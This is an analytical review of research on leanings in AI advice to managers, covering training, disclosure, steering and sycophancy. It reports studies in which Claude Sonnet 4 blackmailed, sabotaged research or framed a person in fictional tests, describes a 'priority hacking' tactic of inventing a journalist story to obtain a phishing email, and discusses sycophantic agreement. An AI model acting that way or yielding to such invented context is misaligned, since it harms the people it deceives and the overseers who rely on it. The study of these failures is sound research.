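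Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, considers the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec similar to the old one. His main criticism, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), is that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Value tradeoffs without a right answer are difficult in this way. An example in which one director wants control, another wants freedom and both have good reasons would teach a model more than one in which a single reply is plainly best.

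Anthropic's approach to everyday choices differs from its approach to politics. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks for "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually". A model with sound values will favor some things over others, so Anthropic is asking for good leanings rather than none. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behavior "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", and the document alone doesn't show whether a leaning is intended. If Claude advises nearly every firm to favor the long term, that could be the judgment Anthropic wanted or an unintended result of training.

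### Whether training can do it

An even random split is hard to teach because no single answer demonstrates it. A conversation in which the model recommends control could belong to a balanced set or a skewed one. Training may also upset the balance of the whole set, since Liu and colleagues found that models can turn a modest majority in their training answers into a larger one. Matching human views has the same difficulty. Equal presentation and conditional answers are easier to teach because one good conversation can demonstrate either.

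It is unclear whether a model that learns this with control and flexibility will also do it with savings and careers. The closest evidence comes from work on misconduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well only reduced the rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples brought it down to about 1%.

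They then tried training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This worked as well on the scenarios and took one twenty-eighth of the text. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the misconduct rate was 19%.

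Training a model on the seven strategy tensions to remove its leaning would probably improve its score on them, but might leave its savings advice as one-sided as before. Researchers could also no longer use those tensions to detect the leaning. It would be better to teach the model why it shouldn't lean, for example because the user hasn't said how much control matters and the model shouldn't decide that silently. Developers could teach this with family and medical dilemmas, then test the model on business strategy.

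However, blackmail is wrong on almost any view, so a trainer knows which answers to reward. To remove a leaning, the trainer first has to choose what counts as neutral. This also limits what we can infer from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents devised training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained on, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Sycophancy is close enough to advice to make the result encouraging, but all ten problems already had public benchmarks with an agreed direction of improvement, and "less sycophantic" is a much clearer target than "neutral about control".

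Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, is more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, since their first attempt had the same problem and their later ones took unusual care. But it is safer to expect that an ordinary attempt to remove a leaning will change behavior only narrowly. Lindsey's team is also developing methods to inspect a model's internal activity, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. These methods might show whether a model had lost its leaning or had only learned to write balanced answers.

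A model can also be neutral on questions that have a right answer. Fisher and colleagues wanted direct answers when they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but it presented several viewpoints 69% of the time and avoided the question in a further 17% of cases. They suspect that Anthropic's emphasis on safety was the cause, but didn't test this. An advisor with the same habit would give a balanced account of the short and long term even to a firm three weeks from insolvency, which has to put the short term first. Anyone who trains a model to be neutral about the manager's question should therefore also test it on similar-looking questions that have a right answer.

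## The case for telling people about the leaning

Developers who can't remove a leaning, or don't want to, could tell people about it so they can allow for it. This would partly answer the complaint that nobody agreed to the leaning, since a manager who knows that a model usually favors control and asks it anyway has accepted that tendency. But disclosure protects the manager only if someone knows the leaning and can state it, the manager pays attention, and the manager then corrects for it by about the right amount.

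### Can models report their own leanings?

Asking a model about its leaning seems to be an unreliable way to learn it, though it is the easiest. *Knowing But Not Doing* found only a weak correlation, 0.32 on average, between models' questionnaire answers and their choices. Rewording the prompts also changed the questionnaire answers by an average of 9.3%, compared with 2.5% for the choices. A developer should therefore publish a model's choices in tests rather than its descriptions of itself.

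Part of the mismatch comes from forcing models to state preferences they barely have. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values with the ranking implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. The two rankings matched better when models could answer "depends" or "equal preference" while stating their values and the researchers counted only the definite answers. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below, because many models rarely took a side. Models can apparently report strong preferences better than weak ones, so their reports are little help on a question as close as the manager's.

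A more direct test is to train a model to make choices using known weights, then ask it what they are. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters, each with random weights on five features of some purchase. One character, Macbeth, was choosing a condo and might care a lot about ceiling height and dislike natural light. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without showing the weights. They then estimated the weights from each model's new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model how heavily it was weighing each feature.

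The reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the actual ones for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which hadn't learned the characters' preferences, scored about zero, so common sense about condos doesn't explain the result. Training the models on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75, and also improved their reports of weights that the researchers hadn't instilled. As a rough guide, if the weights follow a bell curve, a model with a correlation of 0.54 can name the heavier of two considerations about 68% of the time, and one with 0.74 about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

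Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that current evidence shows models monitoring themselves. In one test, four models often reported that someone had tampered with their internal activity when only the prompt was unusual. The researchers also note that accurate reports of decision weights may come from stored self-knowledge and not from observing a decision as it happens. The source of an accurate report need not matter to a manager, but stored knowledge would describe the model's habits and could miss what determined a particular answer.

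Disclosure also requires a model's reports to match its choices. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) separates this from whether the choices follow the preferences its trainers intended. A developer's specification is not enough for disclosure, because it states only what the developer intended.

Any disclosure can also go out of date. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous moral dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, meaning it more readily favored harming one person for a greater total benefit. A disclosure therefore needs a version and a date, and the developer has to repeat the test with each release.

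### Advice moves people who distrust it

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, gave people ChatGPT's advice on dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. The advice changed their judgments even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them. Krügel and colleagues concluded that transparency isn't enough. But knowing that an advisor is a chatbot doesn't tell people which way it leans, so the result counts against only the weakest kind of disclosure.

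Later work extends the finding beyond extreme dilemmas. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people and found that ChatGPT's advice influenced them much as an expert's did, including on some decisions unrelated to morality. The advice had no effect when it recommended taking a small reward immediately. If that holds for newer models, a leaning toward the long term may sway more people than an equally strong leaning toward the short term.

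*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) uses everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 after someone online offers $300. In the first study, 189 people read selfish or altruistic advice labeled as coming from either GPT-4o or a philosopher. Selfish advice made answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale. People rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the label had no detectable effect on how far the advice moved their answers.

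In the second study, 490 people first chatted with an AI that gave either useful or absurd advice. The absurd version suggested daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. People rated it far lower, but when it later gave ordinary advice about a dilemma, it influenced them about as much as the useful version did. A general warning about an advisor could likewise lower people's opinion of it without reducing its influence.

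The third study, of 663 people, varied the reasons. A selfish recommendation with good reasons persuaded no more than the same recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma. Obviously bad reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and resent a low price, pushed people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether an answer seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. Krügel's team also found that adding an argument made no difference, in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025).

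An experiment on flattery comes closest to testing a disclosure about how a model behaves. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no measurable effect. A second banner, which added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust. But people remained about as convinced that they were right and about as willing to repair the relationship. A third banner, which also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being, did no better.

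People evidently noticed the banners, but it is less certain than the title suggests whether they corrected for the flattery. The study treated 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth finding, and its results for how right people felt are compatible with reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20 for the two detailed banners. These banners could still have a small benefit, about as large as the drop in trust. People may also find flattery harder to discount than a leaning toward central control, because they want to believe it.

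### Reasons or recommendations?

If people notice only which option an advisor recommends, they may skip over a disclosure about its reasons. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the recommendation or the reasons matter more to people. They asked 121 people in the United States and Britain to complete a questionnaire on Schwartz's values, then showed them eight dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisors. They used the questionnaire scores to determine which option each participant's values supposedly favored. The table shows the three replies for someone who ranks benevolence above achievement and is deciding whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation. It also shows how often people picked each type of advisor across all eight dilemmas.

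| Advisor | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches decision and reason | Go to the party | Being there shows you care | 31% |
| Matches decision only | Go to the party | It strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Matches reason only | Stay home | Overextending yourself won't sustain the friendship | 40% |

Only one advisor recommended staying home, so anyone who wanted that recommendation had to choose that advisor. This is a simpler explanation than Park and colleagues' suggestion that people like to hear an alternative based on values they share. The other 60% of choices split almost evenly between the two advisors who recommended the party, so the reasons made no detectable difference when the recommendation was the same. This fits Landes and colleagues' finding that good reasons add little to a recommendation. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire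 may not predict what a person would decide in practice.

The participants then considered the same advisors for new tasks, without seeing what the advisors would say. They declined all three 12% of the time when asking for advice, 27% when having a message drafted and 38% when letting the advisor act for them. They no longer preferred the advisor that matched only their reasons. In an exploratory analysis, the third of participants with the strongest priorities declined advice 17% of the time, compared with 5% for the third with the weakest. If that pattern is real, the people who rely most on an advisor may be those whose own priorities are least settled, and who would find it hardest to correct for the advisor's leaning.

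### When human advisors disclose

Much of the evidence on correction concerns people with conflicts of interest, such as a doctor who recommends a drug made by the company that funds her research. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on such conflicts rely on disclosure.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results. The participants were 147 students, and the six jars held $18.16 on average. Advisors examined each jar closely and suggested a value. Estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar from about three feet away for ten seconds, and earned more for accurate answers. Some advisors also earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was too high. For half of the advisors who earned more from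 high estimates, a bold note under the suggestion disclosed how the advisor was paid.

| Average | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

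Disclosure made the advice worse. Suggestions rose by $4.00, while the average gap between suggestions and estimators' answers grew by only $2.47, so estimators discounted more but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisors may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say, and because they feel that a warning gives them moral license to mislead.

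The evidence about the listeners is weaker. The increase in discounting wasn't statistically significant, and the drop in earnings was only close to significant. People also tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average answer was almost exactly right, although individual answers were further off because they varied more.

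A follow-up with 261 people avoided some of these problems. Advisors and estimators stayed in the same pairs while judging four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for $175,000 to about $200,000, and advisors wrote the disclosure by hand. Advisors rewarded for accuracy suggested about $204,500 on average, with or without disclosure. Those rewarded for high estimates suggested $236,137 when the conflict was hidden and $255,394 when they disclosed it. This time estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly, but they had about $19,000 more exaggeration to correct. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further studies in which both mechanisms led advisors to give more biased advice.

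Listeners struggle to discount biased advice even when the advisor doesn't react to the disclosure. Cain also describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the person who supplied the figure wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The misleading figures strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings had no significant effect.

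Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose. A leaning, by contrast, can arise without anyone intending it. Cain points out that most people think of biased advice as deliberate corruption and therefore underestimate unintended bias.

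### Would an AI advisor react in the same way?

The advisor's side of the problem should mostly disappear. A model earns no fee when the manager chooses control, and once training has set a leaning, publishing a web page about it doesn't make it stronger. But a disclosure included in the prompt may change the answer, and a model rewarded for advice that users accept could learn to argue harder when a warning makes them hesitate. The moral license could also pass to the developer, who may feel less need to correct a leaning after announcing it.

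The listener's side of the problem remains with an AI advisor, because the listeners are still people. One advantage of an AI advisor is that researchers can measure its leaning over thousands of cases. The coin estimators knew the direction of their advisors' bias but had to guess its size.

Even with an exact figure for the leaning, a manager doesn't know how much to correct for it. Model X has a strong leaning toward control and barely responds to the facts, while Model Y has a slight leaning and responds strongly. Suppose the facts of a case are equally likely to mildly favor control or freedom. The table shows how likely the facts are to favor the side each model recommends.

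| Recommendation | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten control | 51% | 86% |
| Free the teams | 59% | 90% |

Model X and Model Y both lean toward control, but a manager should weigh their advice differently. The manager should almost ignore Model X when it recommends control, take it a little more seriously when it recommends freedom, and usually listen to Model Y. A useful disclosure therefore has to include a model's responsiveness as well as its leaning. In a perfectly balanced case, where only the manager's priorities can settle the question, neither model's recommendation is evidence about which option is better.

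### Four disclosures for the manager's question

Suppose a model with a leaning of 25 points toward control advises the manager to tighten it. Its developer could disclose the leaning in at least four ways (the figures are invented):

| Form | What the manager reads | Cost to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Published table | "Control or flexibility: recommends control in 75% of balanced cases. Version 3, tested in October." | Finding and understanding a separate page |
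| Sentence in the answer | "I recommend control in about 75% of balanced cases, so my choosing it here means little." | A few seconds every time |
| Strongest case for the other side | "Your teams see an unhappy customer first. If every refund needs head office's approval, some customers will leave before it arrives." | A longer answer and a less clear recommendation |
| Deciding weight | "I gave control 65% of the weight. If you would give it less than 60%, free the teams." | Working out how much control matters |

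The closest evidence for a published table is a writing experiment. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, showed some of 149 Indian and American participants a bar chart of GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions about values. Seeing the chart cut the share of the essay that came from the AI by 20% on average. The essays also contained more unique text, but only when the chart left out the participant's own values, which gives some reason to doubt that a direct comparison would help people correct for the AI's leaning.

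The reduction wasn't specific to the leaning, either. Most of the AI's suggestions were neutral with respect to the values in the chart, so people may have become warier of the AI in general. If a developer's table had a similar effect on advice, and reduced the share of managers who follow the model from 20% to 16%, the leaning would sway 4% of managers instead of 5%. But firms three weeks from insolvency would also become less likely to follow good advice. And Gao and colleagues showed people the chart, whereas most managers would never look for a developer's table.

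A sentence in the answer is harder to miss, but the banner experiment gives little reason to expect it to have much effect. Readers may also stop noticing a sentence that appears in every answer. The sentence would be misleading when the facts settle the question, so the model would have to recognize those cases and leave it out.

If the advisor also presents the strongest case for the other side, the manager can weigh the arguments instead of having to correct for the advisor's bias. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest including several perspectives in answers, but they didn't test this. In Park and colleagues' study, the advisor that opposed people's supposed preference was the most popular, so readers may not mind hearing the other side. However, giving reasons added little to persuasion in Landes and colleagues' study, and a manager might accept the recommendation without reading the case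 against it. The model also has to argue the other side properly, and models sometimes failed to do so in the strategy pilot.

Stating the deciding weight looks the least promising if the manager takes it as a report of what happened inside the model. With a correlation of 0.54, or even 0.74, the stated 65% could be far from the weight the model actually used. But the second half of the statement, the 60% threshold from the original example, holds whatever weight the model used. If the model also shows its scores, the manager can check the arithmetic and substitute their own weight, without guessing how much to discount the advice.

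The evidence for this form concerns whether models can state their weights, not whether people use those weights. A fair test would give managers the same recommendation with each of the four disclosures and with none. It would also need cases where the facts clearly favor control, because a disclosure overcorrects if it makes people reject the recommendation in those cases.

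## The case for fitting advice to the situation and the person

Removing an advisor's leanings or disclosing them still leaves every user with the same advisor. An advisor could instead adapt to the facts of a user's situation or to the user's values. An advisor that adapts to the facts, as contingency theory recommends, would tell a firm whose teams hide losses to tighten control and a firm whose customers wait nine days for a refund to give its teams more freedom. Adapting to values may mean giving two managers with identical facts opposite advice, because one cares more about control and the other about flexibility.

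In the logistic model, fitting to facts means raising the responsiveness b. Fitting to values means replacing the model's fixed intercept a with a number v that the user sets:

logit P(control) = v + b·s

Model X, with an intercept of 2 and responsiveness of 0.2, shows why an advisor needs to fit its advice to both the situation and the person. Raising its responsiveness to 2 cuts its rate of recommending control from 83% to 12% when the facts strongly favor freedom, but it still recommends control 88% of the time in a balanced case. If a manager who values freedom instead sets the intercept to −2 and leaves responsiveness at 0.2, the manager's leaning replaces the model's, and the model recommends control in only 12% of balanced cases. But its advice still depends little on the company's situation, so it recommends freedom 83% of the time even when the facts strongly favor control.

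### Asking before answering

An advisor can't respond to facts it doesn't have, but it can ask for them. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, wrote 30 management problems, each containing three of four kinds of ambiguity: missing information about the situation, a vague term such as "highly effective", two demands that conflict, and a phrase with two readings. Four models had to name the three kinds present. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 96% right, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 92%, GPT-5.1 88% and DeepSeek 3.2 83%. Guessing would get 75%, so these scores are less impressive than they look. The task also indicated that something was missing, which a real advisor has to notice for itself.

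Three management experts then answered Gemini's clarifying questions, and Gemini responded to each problem with none, two or all three of the ambiguities resolved. Claude rated the responses from 1 to 5. The average score for respecting the problem's constraints rose from 3.15 with no ambiguities resolved to 4.53 with all three resolved. Scores for the quality of the reasoning and for agreement with the recommendation also rose. The score for how easily a manager could act on the advice did not change, so a clear plan does not show that the advisor understood the problem.

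These figures are ratings of replies and don't measure how the advice would work in companies. On ten of the problems, the average ratings of 16 practicing managers correlated well with Claude's (0.72), but the managers gave much higher scores, averaging 4.58 against Claude's 3.53. They might have noticed less of an improvement than Claude did.

In one problem, a company has built an AI companion, and test users are becoming emotionally attached to it. The company's constitution forbids features that create dependency, its new investor wants maximum daily use, and a coming AI safety summit may affect the launch. Gemini recommended launching with limits and warnings both before and after the experts' clarifications, and only its reasons and plan changed. One of the experts' answers ranked the constitution above the investor, which is a priority rather than a missing fact. Another stated what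 the summit would decide, which a real manager couldn't know. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing uncertainty that asking questions couldn't remove in practice.

The answers to an advisor's questions can still change its recommendation. Suppose the manager of the dozen local teams gives control 70% of the weight, and the advisor asks two questions about the facts. The scores are invented, and the first row repeats the original example.

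| What the advisor has learned | Tighten (control, flexibility) | Free the teams (control, flexibility) | Totals | Weight on control above which tightening wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8, 3 | 4, 9 | 6.5 and 5.5 | 60% |
| Refunds take nine days because head office signs each one | 8, 1 | 4, 9 | 5.9 and 5.5 | 67% |
| Head office can already see every team's accounts daily | 8, 1 | 6, 9 | 5.9 and 6.9 | 80% |

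The recommendation changed even though the manager's values did not. Before the questions, the answer depended on where the manager's weight fell between 50% and 70%. Afterward, freeing the teams was the better choice throughout that range, so the advisor no longer needed to ask how much control mattered.

Asking questions is useful only if the model uses the answers. In the strategy study, context about the company moved GPT-5's choices by just 11% on average, and Model X would barely react to either of these facts.

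### Three kinds of pluralism

When the facts leave the question open, the user's values have to settle it. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to serve people whose values differ:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents every reasonable answer. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public considers acceptable.
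- **Steerable pluralism:** the model faithfully reflects a value or perspective when someone specifies it.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Distributional pluralism means matching human views, as described earlier, and Overton pluralism resembles equal presentation. Only steerable pluralism lets the user set the advisor's default leaning.

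*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested how many viewpoints models cover. In the study, 1,208 Americans gave their views on topics such as gun control, voted on one another's statements and rated how well replies from eight models represented them. The researchers grouped people who voted alike, and counted a group's viewpoint as covered if the group rated the reply at least 4 out of 5 on average. The models covered 35% to 41% of viewpoints on average. Choosing the best of the eight models' replies for each group would still cover only 69%.

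That threshold may be too strict for this purpose, because a reply that fairly describes six positions might not "mostly" represent anyone who holds just one of them. Training can also raise coverage. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a single small model to give several perspectives. A more serious problem for fitted advice is that models cover fewer viewpoints once the user reveals a belief, as Mundada, Surana and colleagues found in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026). A manager who mentions a lifelong faith in local freedom may therefore hear fewer arguments for control.

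Steering also has to take the model to the right place. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, suggest testing this with

Δ = D(P_0, P_H) − D(P_s, P_H)

where P_H is how the people in question actually answer, P_0 is how the model answers without an instruction, P_s is how it answers with one, and D is the distance between two sets of answers. Suppose managers who call themselves freedom-minded choose freedom in 70% of cases. A model that normally recommends it in 50% of cases jumps to 95% when it learns that it is advising such a manager. It started 20 points away and finished 25 points away, so Δ is negative. The model has responded to a stereotype of the manager.

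Other tests give mixed results:

- *EVALUESTEER* (2025) gave reward models profiles of users' values and preferred style, based on survey data. The best one picked the reply that suited the user about 75% of the time, up from 42%.
- *VALUEFLOW* (2026) found Claude 4 and Phi-4 hard to steer. Models also strengthened a value on request more readily than they weakened one, which is bad news for a user who wants less caution.
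- *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions struggled to adapt to examples in the prompt. A different training method usually brought them back to about the level of their base models.
- *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models with organizations' own decision policies. In one area, models matched the decisions about equally well while differing greatly in how closely they followed the policy behind them. A company that checked only the decisions could miss this until an unusual case came up.

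### When the model and the user pull in opposite directions

Most research on steering looks at single replies, where steering can appear easy. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, for example, values moved in the expected order in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering lasts through a conversation.

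In their experiment, an assistant model talked for ten turns with Gemma 4 31B, which played the user. The assistant was Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B or Llama-3.1-70B. Five scenarios set self-direction against security, and five set universalism against power. In some conversations neither side had a value to promote, in others only the user did, and in the rest both did, either for the same value or for opposing ones. They steered the assistant in four ways:

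- **System prompt:** a standing instruction to favor the value.
- **Adaptive prompt:** another model checks each reply and adds a reminder if the assistant has drifted.
- **Activation steering:** a vector r, which points from one value toward the other, changes the model's internal activations h to h + αr. The number α sets the strength.
- **Soft activation steering:** the same method, with a smaller α when the activations already point the right way.

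This made 570 combinations, each run five times. To measure the result, the researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's activations how strongly it is expressing each of Schwartz's ten values. At each turn t they calculated

A_t = z_t(favored value) − z_t(opposing value)

where z is the probe's standardized score and the favored value is the one the model preferred without instructions. They averaged A_t over the conversation, and used A_10 − A_1 to measure drift.

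Without instructions, all three assistants favored universalism over power and, more strongly, self-direction over security. When only the user pushed, the assistant tended to follow, enough to tip the average toward power but not toward security. When the user and the assistant's steering pushed in opposite directions, the assistant chose the value it already favored in 39 of 48 cases, whichever side was pushing for it.

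Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's bias determines who wins. A simpler description is that two opposing influences of similar strength roughly cancel out, leaving the model's original leaning. The 48 cases also overlap, because they are 12 situations, each tested with four steering methods.

The condition closest to fitted advice is the one where the user and the assistant's instructions both favor the value that the model disfavors, as would happen with a security-minded user who has told the advisor about this priority. With a system prompt, the assistant drifted back toward the value it favored by default between the first and last turns in five of the six combinations of model and value pair. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, moved toward power for three or four turns, then reversed and favored universalism again by turn seven.

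Activation steering led to less drift back but sometimes made the text incoherent. When the steering and the user both pushed Qwen toward security, the model fell into repetitive loops and its coherence score dropped from about 84 out of 100 to 25. The adaptive versions of both methods reduced these problems in some cases but did not solve them.

The effect of a system prompt can fade over a conversation, which a test of a single reply would miss. In one condition, a system prompt told Qwen to favor self-direction while the user pushed for security. Qwen's score was 2.10 on the first turn and between 0.1 and 0.4 on later turns.

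All three assistants are far weaker than today's leading models, which may follow an instruction for longer. The user was simulated. The probe was moderately accurate, but no one compared it with human judgments, and it measures the values a model expresses, which may not match what the model recommends. Still, a manager in a long conversation could sensibly repeat the priorities before asking for a final recommendation.

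### Priorities that depend on the story

Tang and colleagues draw a model's priorities as a graph, with an arrow between each pair of values showing which one the model puts first. The arrows can reverse with the context. For example, a novelist may want creativity to outrank accuracy, while a researcher may want accuracy to come first. The arrows can also form a loop, so that no consistent ranking exists. For dilemmas with no accepted answer, Tang and colleagues list three options without choosing among them: the model could refuse, present several perspectives, or let users set its priorities before they begin.

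Tang and colleagues also warn about "priority hacking", in which people invent context to change a model's priorities. In their example, someone claims to be a journalist exposing a company that dumps toxic waste, and asks for a phishing email to obtain its documents. The story appeals to justice so that the model will set safety aside. They propose, but don't test, having the model check such claims against outside sources and return to its default priorities if the claims prove false.

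In the manager's company, a director who wants more control could falsely tell the advisor that three teams have hidden losses, then show the advisor's recommendation to the board. An advisor with access to the accounts could catch this, but it couldn't check a false claim about what the directors value.

### When fitting becomes flattery

Most users who mislead an advisor do so unintentionally, by describing the situation as they would like to see it. An advisor that fits its advice to the user may then repeat the user's view with better arguments. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka argue that this "sycophantic consensus" is a bigger failure in current assistants than leaving out viewpoints.

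Agreement isn't always sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as inappropriate only when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. An advisor can appropriately tell a manager who values local freedom, "Given how much you value quick local decisions, free the teams," but should not agree that hidden losses don't matter. In the logistic model, the manager's values belong in v and should not change s, the advisor's reading of the facts. The manager's hopes for a particular answer should have no effect.

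People's values are hard to separate from the advice they hope to hear, because the two usually match. A manager who values freedom, for example, usually hopes to be told to give teams more of it. Researchers could separate the two with cases where they conflict, such as a manager who values freedom but hopes to be told to tighten control because that would end an argument with the board.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. A previous conversation with a different person also raised it, while long analytical text on other topics lowered it slightly. Personal context may therefore increase agreement even when it contains no information about the user.

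In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Giving models a memory profile of the user made their personal advice more agreeable by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, so memory doesn't always have this effect.

Clarifying questions carry the same risk, because the answers can be wrong. Ozturk Birim and colleagues gave four models a plan that defined "broad market adoption" of a global product as 100 users in the first month. Only Claude objected. Another plan required moving half of a product's customers to a new format without losing any sales of the old one. Claude and Gemini objected, GPT-5.1 noticed the problem but tried to comply, and DeepSeek accepted the requirement. The study used only one scenario for each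 kind of flaw, so it can't rank the models, but it shows that an advisor may build on a user's mistake.

Fitting advice honestly to a manager's priorities can also make a company one-sided. Suppose the manager gives control 40% of the weight and flexibility 60%. With the original scores, freeing the teams comes out ahead whenever control gets less than 60% of the weight, so the advisor recommends it every time the question comes up. After ten such decisions, the company has almost no control over its teams, even though the manager considers control nearly as important as flexibility.

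### Speaking up for the neglected side

Paradox theory suggests a reply to this objection. If an organization needs both sides of a tradeoff over time, a good advisor should look at the whole series of decisions and argue for the side it has neglected. A model that does this goes against the user's habits but still follows the user's stated priorities.

Here is one simple way to do it. The advisor follows the facts when they clearly favor a side. Otherwise it recommends freedom, as the manager prefers, unless control has fallen at least one decision behind its 40% share:

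shortfall before decision t = 0.4 × (t − 1) − number of earlier decisions for control

The table compares this advisor with one that uses only the facts and the manager's values. The shortfall applies if the company follows the tracking advisor.

| Decision | Clear facts | Control's shortfall | Values-only advisor | Tracking advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who approves refunds? | None | 0 | Teams | Teams |
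| 2. Who sets local prices? | None | 0.4 | Teams | Teams |
| 3. Who hires staff? | None | 0.8 | Teams | Teams |
| 4. Who chooses suppliers? | None | 1.2 | Teams | Head office |
| 5. Who runs local advertising? | None | 0.6 | Teams | Teams |
| 6. Who approves safety procedures? | A regulator requires one office | 1.0 | Head office | Head office |
| 7. Who sets opening hours? | None | 0.4 | Teams | Teams |
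| 8. Who plans shifts? | None | 0.8 | Teams | Teams |
| 9. Who orders flood repairs? | Head office can't be reached | 1.2 | Teams | Teams |
| 10. Who manages customer data? | None | 1.6 | Teams | Head office |

The values-only advisor recommends control in one of the ten decisions, and only because a regulator demands it, while the tracking advisor recommends it in three. In decision 9, control is overdue but the facts favor the teams, so the tracking advisor waits.

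The advisor should explain itself when it departs from the manager's usual preference. In decision 4 it could say:

> The last three decisions all gave power to the teams. You told me control is 40% of what matters to you, so I'll make the case for buying centrally. Twelve teams ordering together would get better prices, and you would see what each one spends. If you still prefer local suppliers, that's consistent with your priorities too.

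The evidence for this proposal runs out partway through:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Answers to clarifying questions improve advice | Tested, using AI ratings of replies to invented problems |
| Users can change which values a model expresses | Tested, though the change often fades within ten turns |
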